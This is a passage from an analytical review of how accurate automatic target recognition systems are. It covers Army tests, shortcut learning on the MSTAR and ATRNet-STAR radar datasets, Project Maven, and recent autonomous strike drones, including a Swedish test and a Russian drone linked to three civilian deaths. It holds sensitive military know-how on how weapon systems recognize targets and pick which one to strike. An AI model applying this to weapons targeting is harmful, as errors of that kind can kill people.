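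Another evaluation tested an algorithm with templates of ten targets while varying the clutter and the sensor's resolution. Clutter reduced the maximum detection rate by up to 40 percent and greatly increased false alarms. Trained observers had to label each scene as having low, medium or high clutter, because nobody had found a reliable way to measure it. The label also depends on the target. An infrared image of an American desert has a lot of clutter for someone looking for people, because cacti resemble them, but very little for someone looking for vehicles. A developer's claim to have tested in "high clutter" is therefore hard to check without the images.

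In the Army's tests, recognizers from the early 1980s detected no more than 70 percent of targets in low clutter, and their recognition was little better than guessing. Ratches and colleagues, who ran the tests, reported that performance also fell significantly when the targets or the environment differed from the training data. Their finding directly supports the critics, though they did not publish the size of the drop.

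By the 1990s detection had risen to about 80 percent in low to medium clutter, and recognition had improved more. The gain was probably larger than the scores suggest, because the independent evaluators only began testing in clutter in 1988. In 1984 and 1986 the recognizers produced so many false alarms that the evaluators, like contractors, needed easy conditions to get a useful measurement, so they used images with no clutter.

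### Three vehicles or eight

Clare Walters, one of the review's authors, gave the same images to people and to recognizers. The clutter was fairly light, and the people had to name a vehicle even when they were unsure. One group of recognizers chose among three vehicle types and another group among eight. These are the averages, with labeling measured only for targets that the person or machine had detected:

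| Measure | Recognizers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 69% | 68% |
| False alarms per square degree of the scene | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| Correct labels, three types | 71% | 66% |
| Correct labels, eight types | 29% | 59% |

By citing only the first and third rows, a company could have truthfully said that machines were as good as people. In the other two rows, the machines produced 35 times as many false alarms as people did and, with eight types to choose from, labeled only half as many targets correctly. When the target was an M60 tank, they called it an M163 anti-aircraft vehicle slightly more often than they called it an M60.

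Random guessing would give 33 percent with three types and 12.5 percent with eight, so some decline was inevitable. Different recognizers also handled the two lists, and the group given eight types may have been weaker. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a high score on a short list of targets may be a poor guide to performance on a longer one.

### Radar tests on withheld data

The third-party radar evaluations that the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board cited in 2005 varied many of the conditions on MSTAR's list. The withheld images covered three depression angles, several backgrounds, partly hidden vehicles, different versions of the same vehicle, and changes in the positions of doors, turrets and hatches.

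Setting the detector to find 50 percent of the targets instead of 90 percent raised the share of detected targets that the algorithms identified correctly from 85 to 95 percent, because the targets it still found were easier to identify. But the share of all targets that were both found and correctly identified fell from about 77 to about 48 percent.

The 85 percent is a respectable result under varied conditions, and it suggests that recognizers did not work only on images almost identical to their training data. But the board did not break the figure down by condition or say how closely the training images matched each test, so an algorithm could have done very well on familiar variants and badly on vehicles behind trees.

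For searching large areas, the board compared false alarm rates with the level needed to screen the images that one Global Hawk surveillance drone could collect at full speed. At a coarser resolution of one meter, the rates were up to 100 times too high. Human analysts would not have had time to check all the reported detections.

The board also mentioned a program that upgraded its sensor between development and production. The recognizer then performed worse because its expensive library of target images came from the older sensor. The new sensor was enough to make the training data less representative, even if none of the critics' four conditions changed.

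### What the experts concluded

The board based its overall judgment on briefings and interviews as well as test results. It found no "silver bullet" that would greatly improve target recognition in the near term. It wrote that developers were naturally "overly enthusiastic" about performance, particularly for new or proposed sensors. It recommended an independent center to test and certify recognizers before the Air Force bought them.

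The panel's chairman worked for Raytheon, and other members came from defense contractors and research organizations. Their criticism of developers is more credible because it went partly against their own interests. Their recommendation to keep investing in recognition research calls for more caution, as does their praise for the Air Force Research Laboratory, which supplied three of the panel's advisers. The panel did not publish a comparison of developers' claims with independent scores, so its remark about enthusiasm is expert opinion.

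Other specialists also saw both useful progress and unmet needs. Dudgeon thought in 1998 that recognizers could solve problems with known targets, uniform backgrounds and enough image detail, but did less well when targets varied or other man-made objects were nearby. In *Automatic Target Recognition Update 2002*, Lupo (2002) told an industry conference that template matching was already useful to the military and helped people search large drone images, but that the field still needed recognition under extended conditions, far more target types and fewer false alarms. He labeled his chart of the state of the art strictly his own opinion.

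Ratches was harsher in 2011, when he called available performance "largely deficient" compared with military requirements. He blamed false alarms, clutter and the variety of targets, and warned that operators might switch off a recognizer that produced too many false alarms. But he accepted that recognizers could help people in fairly simple scenes, and cited evidence that a person could find targets about ten times faster with one than alone.

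Ratches knew the Army's tests well, but he acknowledged that his judgment was hard to substantiate without classified literature. He also wrote that government evaluators and companies regularly disagreed about whether the training and test images fairly represented the mission. The companies' concern was reasonable, because nobody can sample every condition and the evaluator's choice of hard cases can lower a score.

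These experts agreed on the main weaknesses, but they did not reach their views independently. Ratches helped write both Army reviews, and specialists from the laboratories that developed or tested recognizers advised the Air Force panel. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be.

### Why the results cannot be matched to contractors' claims

To show that a company exaggerated, an investigator would need its claim, the conditions attached to it, and an independent test of the same version of the recognizer. The published Army results are not detailed enough to show this. Ratches and colleagues described only general classes of algorithms, partly because some developers had placed proprietary restrictions on their work. Many of the detailed results are classified.

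The evaluations can still help a reader judge how plausible a claim is. If a company in the early 1980s had promised that its infrared recognizer would detect 95 percent of targets in ordinary clutter, the Army's ceiling of 70 percent in low clutter would have been a strong reason to doubt it. The same promise for hot tanks on an empty range might have been true. The Army's record is also less informative about recognizers that companies developed with their own money, since those may never have been sent to Fort Belvoir.

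Secrecy could hurt honest developers too, because a company whose recognizer did well in a classified test could not publish the result to answer its critics. It also kept realistic images from many university researchers, who had to develop algorithms using images of civilian vehicles on American highways. MSTAR's public images let outsiders work with pictures of military vehicles and run tests that others could repeat. By early 2004 the Air Force had compiled a list of 150 papers that used the images.

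## What networks learn from the MSTAR radar images

The public MSTAR images became the usual test for radar recognizers. Researchers usually train a neural network on images of ten vehicle types seen at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on the same types at 15 degrees. Networks now label about 99 percent of the test images correctly. But most of each image is ground, and experiments since 2004 have found that recognizers can often identify the vehicle type from the ground alone.

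### The same ground twice

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, explain how a network can learn to recognize a vehicle by the ground around it. The standard training and test sets show the same vehicles, in the same configuration and at the same spots, viewed by the radar from almost the same directions. Each vehicle therefore appears with the same patch of ground in both sets. If one tank stood on thicker grass than the others, a network could identify it by the grass.

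Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured one clue of this kind, the ratio of a vehicle's average brightness to that of the surrounding clutter. In the training images, the BTR-70 personnel carrier is about 3 times as bright as its surroundings and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun about 7 times. The ratios in the test images are nearly the same. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the plants affect the radar echo, and therefore the ratio. The ratio also depends on how strongly the vehicle itself reflects radar.

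Using such a clue is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network bases its answers on something that happens to go with the right label in the training data but has no necessary connection with the object it is supposed to recognize. The shortcut works as long as the test data contain the same coincidence. *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* points out that the vehicle is always near the center of the image, so a network may come to depend on the vehicle's position as well as on ground texture.

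### The story of the tanks and the weather

People often illustrate shortcut learning with a story about a military neural network. In the common version, the US Army wants a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly on photographs held back from training, but no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers have photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognize the weather.

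*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web page that collects many versions of the story, concludes that it probably never happened. The details vary, and few versions give a source. In some, the clue is the time of day, while the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in how a laboratory had developed two rolls of film. In others, the task is to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The earliest printed version that participants in an online discussion, *machine learning and unintended consequences*, found dates from 1992. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* quotes that version, which already calls the story a "legend". Fraser (1998) retold it on his website with a warning that it might be apocryphal.

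The story may have started with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email quoted in the online discussion, Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been made on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. His account reverses the weather of the common version. Because he was recalling a guess he made from the audience, it is not evidence that the network failed. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the original researchers had put their data together in a way that avoided the problem. The page recommends that people stop repeating the story and use real examples of biased data, and the MSTAR images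 are one such example.

### Early warnings and later measurements

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces the discovery to two conference papers, one by Schumacher and Rosenbach at a NATO symposium in 2004 and one by Schumacher and Schiller at an international radar conference in 2005. They showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They also warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold under real conditions.

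Other researchers later found the same problem in neural networks. Shaya cites a 2018 experiment by Heiligers and Huizing, whose network was 97.6 percent accurate but relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Also in 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it labeled more than 40 percent of the images correctly.

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, took a network that had learned from whole images and blacked out parts of the test images:

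| Visible parts of the test images | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter hurt recognition almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The network may have failed partly because it hadn't been trained on images with large black areas, so this doesn't prove that it relied on the two equally. The results also varied a lot between vehicles. The network recognized the ZSU-23-4 in 99 percent of images when only the vehicle was visible, and the BTR-70 in 70 percent when only the clutter was visible. Belloni and colleagues add that the clutter may contain some legitimate information, since radar waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground can leave echoes outside the vehicle's outline.

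Li and colleagues wanted a single figure for how much each part of the image contributes. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the clutter (C), the vehicle (V) and the shadow (S), and the winnings are the network's score for the correct label. If v is the score when only the listed parts are visible, the contribution of the clutter is:

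⅓ [v(C) − v(nothing)] + ⅙ [v(C,V) − v(V)] + ⅙ [v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓ [v(C,V,S) − v(V,S)]

Each bracket is the gain from adding the clutter to what was already visible, and the weights average that gain over every order in which the three parts could be revealed. Li and colleagues filled the hidden parts with random noise and calculated the shares for eight networks, including these four:

| Network | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
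|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 96% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98% |

Of the eight networks, AM-CNN had the smallest clutter share and ConvNeXt-Tiny the largest, yet their test accuracy differed by only about one percentage point. A buyer comparing the two scores could not tell that ConvNeXt-Tiny depended nearly twice as much on ground clutter.

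To find out what the networks were using, Li and colleagues changed the brightness of the clutter so that the ratio of vehicle to clutter brightness no longer indicated the vehicle type. The clutter share fell from 36 to 7 percent for A-ConvNet, a small network, but only from 50 to 45 percent for ConvNeXt-Tiny. This much larger network probably also used the texture of the ground, which the change left intact. Test accuracy fell for all eight networks, by 3 to 15 percentage points.

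The exact shares are less reliable than the general pattern because they depend on what replaces the hidden parts and on vehicle outlines from computer models, which don't always match the radar image.

### Training without the vehicle

Shaya instead asked how well a network can do if it never sees the vehicle. He trained separate networks on different versions of the images and tested each on the version it was trained on. The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, which had already been trained to classify ordinary photographs. Each result is the average of three training runs.

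For the background-only version, he blacked out a square around the vehicle. The square was the same size in every image of a dataset, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. He also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels. Otherwise, a very bright vehicle could have made the background look darker, leaving a trace even after he removed the vehicle. For the vehicle-only version, he kept the square and blacked out everything else.

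Shaya used both MSTAR and a newer set of radar images, described in *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology created the newer set to replace MSTAR, which more than half of radar recognition studies still used. They used a drone to collect images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses and trucks, in a city, a factory area, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The vehicles are not always in the center of the image, so the black square moves with them, and its position might reveal the type of vehicle. Shaya tested this by training another network on the square's position alone.

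| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Position of the square only | not needed | 5.2% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

With a square covering the vehicle, the networks were about 7 times as accurate as chance on MSTAR and 25 times as accurate on ATRNet-STAR. The square's position explains very little of this. On MSTAR, the square left only a 16-pixel-wide frame visible at the edge of the image. A smaller square gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9 percent, so the clues are spread across the ground, not just next to the vehicle. Shaya could not say what caused them, because the relevant details of the MSTAR collection are not public.

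The background-only figure of 73.3 percent measures how well a network can identify the vehicle's type from the background alone. It does not mean that a network trained on whole images gets three-quarters of its answers from the ground, because a network that can also use the vehicle may largely ignore the background. The figures for vehicle and background also add up to far more than 100 percent, so they can't be shares of one score. To find out how much a particular network uses the background, researchers have to change the images after training, as Belloni and colleagues did. Their network got only 23 percent from clutter alone.

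The vehicle-only results show that a network doesn't need the distant background to score well on MSTAR. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) put the typical MSTAR vehicle at about 40 by 40 pixels, so more than half of the 64 by 64 square that Shaya kept for this test was still ground or shadow. But in their paper, *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, accuracy rose as they removed more of the background, and was highest with their narrowest images, which were also 40 by 40 pixels. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the 99 percent score entirely to the grass. The score may still be optimistic, because the test shows the same vehicles as the training set.

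The ATRNet-STAR result has a likely explanation that Shaya did not test. The dataset's standard split randomly assigns 70 percent of the images to training and 30 percent to testing. The radar recorded each view in four polarizations (combinations of the orientations of the outgoing and returning waves), which produced four images of the same vehicle on the same ground. If Liu and colleagues assigned the images one by one, about 97 percent of the test images have at least one other image of the same view in the training set. A network could then match the ground almost exactly, even though the dataset covers five scenes. The shared views would also make the vehicle easier to recognize, so the 90.8 percent may be too high as well.

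Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X, a network already trained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds. Its accuracy on whole images was practically the same as ConvNeXt's, but with the vehicle removed it beat ConvNeXt by about 6 points on MSTAR and 4 on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya took this to mean that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the result shows only that it can use the background better when the vehicle is missing. He suggested that it had learned a lot about terrain from its earlier training, but did not test this.

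### New scenes

ATRNet-STAR allows a fairly direct test of the critics' claim about familiar ranges, because the same 40 vehicle types appear in different places at the same depression angles. In one of the official splits, the network trains on sandstone and bare soil and is then tested in the city, the factory area and the woodland. Shaya also checked each network on unused images from the training scenes:

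| What the network saw | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Seeing the background helped slightly on familiar ground but lowered accuracy by 8 points on new ground, with a drop in all three new scenes. This is better evidence than the background-only scores that a network trained on whole images uses the background, because removing it should have made little difference if the network had ignored it.

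But the background accounts for only a small part of the decline. Accuracy on whole images fell by 74 points, and removing the background recovered 8 of them. The vehicle-only network still lost 64 points. Some of that loss may come from the ground left inside the 80-pixel-wide square, since a typical vehicle spanned about 45 pixels. The vehicles also look different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues note that buildings can block the radar's view of a vehicle and that nearby trees add their own echoes.

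The new scenes were therefore harder as well as unfamiliar, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Training in the city and testing on bare soil would help. The viewing angles also differed slightly, because the drone imaged vehicles every 5 degrees in the city but every 30 degrees on the training ground. Many of the city images therefore show sides that the network had never seen. This probably isn't the main cause of the low accuracy in the city, because accuracy was almost as low in the factory area, where the views were also 30 degrees apart.

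The result still supports the critics. A developer who tested this network only on images of sandstone and bare soil held out from training could honestly report 97 percent, but a user who took it to a city would get 22 percent. Better methods only reduce the gap. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the best network reached 33.6 percent in the new scenes. It had also learned to outline the vehicle, which may have helped it ignore the ground.

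### Viewing angles

The standard MSTAR test changes the depression angle by only 2 degrees. Shaya measured the effect of larger changes using ATRNet-STAR, which has images at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. He trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of these angles and tested them on the angles left out. Every network got 230 images of each vehicle type, so those trained on more angles did not have more data.

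| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 57% | 37% and 73% |
| 30 degrees | 39% | 30% and 47% |
| 45 degrees | 26% | 22% and 30% |

Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 percent accurate when tested at that same angle. Accuracy fell as the gap between training and test angles widened, as expected if the critics are right about collection geometry.

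Accuracy depends on more than the size of the gap between training and test angles. Networks trained at 30 degrees were 71 percent accurate at 45 degrees, but those trained at 45 degrees were only 42 percent accurate at 60 degrees, also a 15-degree gap. Networks trained on shallower views seem to have particular trouble with steep ones. Shaya suggested that shadows and the strongest reflections change fastest at steep angles, but did not test this. Because he used whole images, some of the drop in accuracy may also come from changes in how the ground looks.

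With the number of training images fixed, adding more angles didn't help unless one of them was closer to the test angle. At a gap of 15 degrees, average accuracy was 58 percent with one training angle and 56 percent with three. Adding a distant angle could even reduce accuracy, since it left fewer images from the more useful one. This isn't a reason to avoid flying at more angles, however, because doing so normally yields more images.

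The limit of 230 images per type probably makes the losses at small gaps look worse than they need to be. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt network at 15 degrees with nearly three times as many images. The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable, because the test images and training methods differed:

| Test angle, after training at 15 degrees | Shaya | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
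| 30 degrees | 55% | 63% |
| 45 degrees | 41% | 45% |
| 60 degrees | 22% | 21% |

The extra images seem to have helped at the smallest gap and made no difference at the largest. Accuracy also depends on which side of the vehicle the radar sees. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on images from one 60-degree sector around the vehicles and tested them on images from the rest of the circle, the best network was 29 percent accurate.

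These percentages may not hold for a military recognizer, because a task with 40 civilian vehicles, many of them similar cars, may be harder than one with ten military types. Shaya ran the angle experiment with only one kind of network, and the dataset has no angles less than 15 degrees apart, so the experiment can't show how quickly accuracy falls over the first few degrees. The direction of the effect is better supported, because all ten networks that Liu and colleagues tested also did worse as the angle moved further from 15 degrees.

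### Gaps in the reference library

A real recognizer will usually have reference images of most vehicles at most angles, but not every vehicle at every angle. Shaya imitated this by giving a network images of all 40 types at one angle and of only 30 types at a second angle. He then tested the network at the second angle. He ran the experiment four times, leaving out a different group of ten types each time, so every type was missing once.

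| Training and test angle | No type has images at the test angle | Missing types, when the other 30 have them | The 30 types that have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 45 degrees | 71% | 69% | 86% |
| 15 and 45 degrees | 41% | 29% | 81% |
| 15 and 60 degrees | 22% | 9% | 69% |

Adding reference images for other vehicles made the types still missing them harder to recognize. At the largest gap, accuracy on the missing types fell from 22 to 9 percent. The network labeled 89.5 percent of their images as one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. Those labels made up about 98 percent of its mistakes on the missing types, compared with about 77 percent if its mistakes had been random.

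Shaya attributed this to another shortcut. Every training image from the second angle showed one of the same 30 vehicles, so the network apparently learned that any image that looks like it came from that angle must show one of them.

This bears on the critics' complaint about known targets. A test limited to the 30 well-documented types would show 69 percent accuracy at 60 degrees, but it would not show that the network gives those types' names to other vehicles. Shaya called these errors confident misidentifications. He reported only the labels and not the network's confidence in them, so a system might be able to catch some of the errors by rejecting uncertain answers. The networks in the experiment could only output one of the 40 names.

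As a safeguard, he proposed that the recognizer compare the angle of each new image with the angles in its library and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This would be easy because the angle of the radar is always known. But the recognizer would have to check the library for every vehicle that might be present, not only the one the network named, because in most of these errors the named vehicle does have images at the right angle. If ten types on the list have no images at 60 degrees, the recognizer might have to send every image from that angle to an analyst.

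Developers can also fill the gaps with simulated images, but the quality of those images depends on how much the developer knows about the target. Camus and colleagues examined a public dataset called SAMPLE, which pairs real MSTAR images with simulated ones. Its creators modeled the actual vehicles from the MSTAR collection, using notes and photographs to copy details such as the position of movable parts. They also shifted the real images to line up with the simulated ones, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. In an earlier study that trained networks only on these simulated images, the best method for a single network recognized 91 percent of the real ones, and averaging the answers of several networks raised this to almost 95 percent.

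Camus and colleagues then made their own simulated images from vehicle models they found on the internet, with some turrets pointing the wrong way and some equipment missing. The training method that had reached 91 percent accuracy now reached 20 percent on real MSTAR images, or 31 percent when they randomly shifted the training images to make the network less sensitive to the vehicle's position. This drop is not entirely due to knowing less about the vehicles, because the new test also covered views from every side and a partly different set of vehicle types. They raised accuracy to 75 percent by varying the simulated images much more during training and using a technique that makes networks less sensitive to small changes in the pixels. They work for the company that develops the simulator, so they had an interest in showing that its images were useful. Even so, their best result without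 detailed knowledge of the targets was about 20 points below the earlier study's best result with it.

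## Reports from recent military systems

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognizer that failed when the view changed, much as Shaya's networks did at new depression angles. The program at first performed well on data from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, but then did poorly on data from another sensor searching for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to the news article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said that with the second sensor the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

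The 90 percent describes the program's confidence, not its success rate as the article's title suggests. Many recognizers calculate a confidence for each answer without knowing what was really on the ground. If that confidence is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers given at 90 percent confidence are right. Simpson may have meant that the program's average confidence was 90 percent, or that its confidence was high on 90 percent of the images. In the second case, at least 65 of every 100 answers were both confident and wrong, and sending low-confidence answers to an analyst would have caught at most 10 of the 75 errors.

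Simpson did not say that anyone had advertised the program as 90 percent accurate, so this is not a case of a contractor exaggerating. He blamed the people who had "fed it the wrong training data" and still wanted the Air Force to pursue the technology.

The drop fits the critics' claim about collection geometry, but the sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle. The number of missiles could matter a lot, depending on the scoring rule. If the program had to find every missile in an image, one that found each missile 70 percent of the time would succeed in only 24 percent of images with four missiles, assuming independent misses. Simpson's remark is weaker evidence than a test report, which would give the scoring rule, the number of images and the accuracy in the first test. He had little reason to invent a failure in his own service, though he was using the story to make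 a point about training data.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, attributes such brittleness to training data that has too many images from one angle and too few from others. Developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but the military may have many overhead images of a foreign missile and almost none from any other angle.

### Project Maven's accuracy

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses AI to find objects in images from drones and satellites. Google began developing it around 2017, and Palantir took it over after Google declined to renew its contract in 2018. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, reports that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy.

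Bloomberg published lower figures in early 2024. According to Nordot's account of them, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60 percent, and only 30 percent in snow. The earlier 80 percent figure covered people and buildings as well as vehicles, while the 60 percent figure covered tanks in several kinds of imagery, so the difference does not prove that the earlier figure was inflated.

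The figure for snow is more useful because it compares one system's performance on one kind of target in different conditions. It supports the critics' claim about weather. It also shows that the 60 percent average is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of images. If that average included snow, Maven's accuracy on the other images would have been about 63 percent if 10 percent of all the images were snowy, and 80 percent if 40 percent were.

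Snow could have lowered the score by hiding the tanks or by making the images unlike Maven's training data. The soldiers' score on the same snowy images would help separate these causes. If they also did badly, the images were probably poor, but if they still recognized most of the tanks, the algorithm or its training was more likely at fault.

People check Project Maven's suggestions, so they may catch its errors before acting on them. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which the program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise showed that the process could work from image to launcher, but a test on one tank cannot establish how often the program identifies targets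 correctly.

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned at a September 2026 congressional hearing whether a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information or time to challenge the machine. If so, a test that gave analysts unlimited time would overstate how many errors they would catch in combat.

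Accounts since 2024 have stressed adoption and speed. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps put Maven to use and counted it among the military's successes in working with technology companies. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that AI tools had significantly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran. These findings are evidence that the tools are useful, but not that they recognize targets better. If a tool lets analysts search twice as many images at the same accuracy, they will find twice as many targets and make twice as many mistakes.

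### The Swedish drone

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that a Swedish drone had chosen a target and bombed it by itself. The flight took place in January, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). The drone, which carried software from the Swedish startup Scaleout Systems, flew over a snowy test range and detected several objects. It ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

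People set the mission's limits and pressed the start button, and Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a map a person had drawn. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but did not intervene. The headline of Downing (2026), *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, nevertheless included the words "no human input and zero external comms". The software may not have needed the link to select its target, but the headline describes a more independent flight than the one InternetUA reported. BAE Systems Bofors, the arms manufacturer that held the demonstration, claimed less than the press did and did not mention the hit in its own press release.

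Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how the system works. A small vision model on the drone labels objects in each camera frame and gives each label a confidence. The software then estimates how far away each object is:

distance = focal length in pixels × real size of the object ÷ its size in the image in pixels

To estimate a vehicle's distance, the software uses the known size of the vehicle type it assigns to it. If it classifies a vehicle three meters high as a type four meters high, it will overestimate the distance by a third. A scoring formula ranks the detected objects by criteria that people can set for the mission, and the drone pursues the one with the highest score. If the drone loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking.

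The system therefore depends on a known list of targets both to name objects and to determine their distance. Scaleout lists three target types for its tests at Karlskoga: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The engineering vehicle in the press reports is not among them. It may have stood in for one of the three, or the accounts may describe different flights, since Scaleout calls the drone an Airolit S1 and InternetUA calls it BAE's ALMA. Without knowing which label the software gave the engineering vehicle, outsiders cannot tell whether the drone hit a correctly identified target or a mislabeled one.

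Scaleout reports that the drone located targets to within one or two meters and processed each frame in about 30 milliseconds. It gives no recognition rate, false alarm rate or number of flights. The company tested at −18°C, over snow and in heavy fog, and admits that these conditions "challenged" its detection models. It also warns that camouflage and new kinds of target will degrade a model that isn't updated. It does not describe its training images. If they included Swedish winter scenes, snow, which apparently halved Maven's accuracy, may have been an ordinary condition for the model.

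Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) reports that a screen at the demonstration showed the vehicle's abbreviation and an identification probability of 89 percent. Like Simpson's 90 percent, this figure was the machine's confidence, which readers could easily mistake for its accuracy. The Air Force program's confidence scores were about as high when it was mostly wrong.

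The description "NATO-backed" is not evidence of accuracy. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* explains that DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defense startups, selected Scaleout as one of its 2025 innovators.

### Other drone trials

Scout AI, an American startup, held a closed test in central California. According to TechSpot, a person entered a command phrase, a large AI model planned the mission, and smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones carried it out. The system located the target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. One success in one trial excludes only true success rates below 5 percent, by the formula used earlier for five hits in five shots.

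Other widely publicized strikes are even weaker evidence of target recognition. Army Recognition describes a demonstration by the drone software company Auterion in which several drones hit an inflatable tank in a snowy field. This was a reasonable test of whether the drones could attack together without interfering with each other. In a recognition test, however, an inflatable tank would be a confuser, and attacking it could count as an error. In Auterion's Florida test, the operator assigned three targets and authorized the strikes, according to Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program*. The software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach, so it did not have to determine what counted as a target.

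Soldiers have also tried drones that search and leave the decision to people. In trials on Salisbury Plain in England, Australian, British and American operators assigned the search areas and launched up to six drones at a time. The drones divided up an area, scanned it and sent back images, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). A soldier's success in such a trial would depend on both how well the software picked out candidates and how well the soldier judged the images.

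*Developing drone technology for future warfare*, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes ANVIL, a vision system that soldiers can adapt to new targets and changed conditions within 24 hours. Three Army units are receiving it. If it works as described, it would weaken the critics' complaint about fixed target lists, because a recognizer that failed on a new vehicle could identify it a day later. Someone would still have to notice the failure and obtain suitable images. The laboratory calls the identification "rapid and accurate" but gives a figure only for the speed. Readers are no more able to check this government agency's claim than they would be to check a contractor's.

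More training data from real battles could also help. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on that footage. Combat video should include damaged vehicles, bad light and camouflage that a test range may lack. But neighboring video frames are nearly identical, so testers would have to hold out whole flights and locations from training rather than random frames.

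### Reports from combat

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe it chose its own final target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. The drones that attacked the city carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for a link to an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone transmitted no radio signals. Investigators also found stored terrain images for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of targets the software had been trained to recognize. They think an operator chose a site, such as a gas station, and the drone then looked for something there to hit, such as propane tanks.

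This is reasonable evidence that Russia was testing automatic target selection, but not of how accurate it was. The code could show which targets were on the list without showing how often the software found them. The deaths do not establish its accuracy either. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone was heading for a gas station when it crashed into a wall, and its wreckage killed the three people. It may never have had the chance to identify a tank, correctly or incorrectly.

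Some of the other drones failed to explode. That weapon fault could also have occurred in a drone that had recognized its target perfectly. A flat battery, an overheated computer or a lost radio link is likewise distinct from a recognition error. Outdated intelligence is harder to classify from the outside. If planners send a weapon to a building that soldiers left years ago, and the software correctly matches the building to its stored picture, the strike is a terrible mistake but not a recognition error. Licata's formula for finding the intended target had a separate term for whether the planning data were still current.

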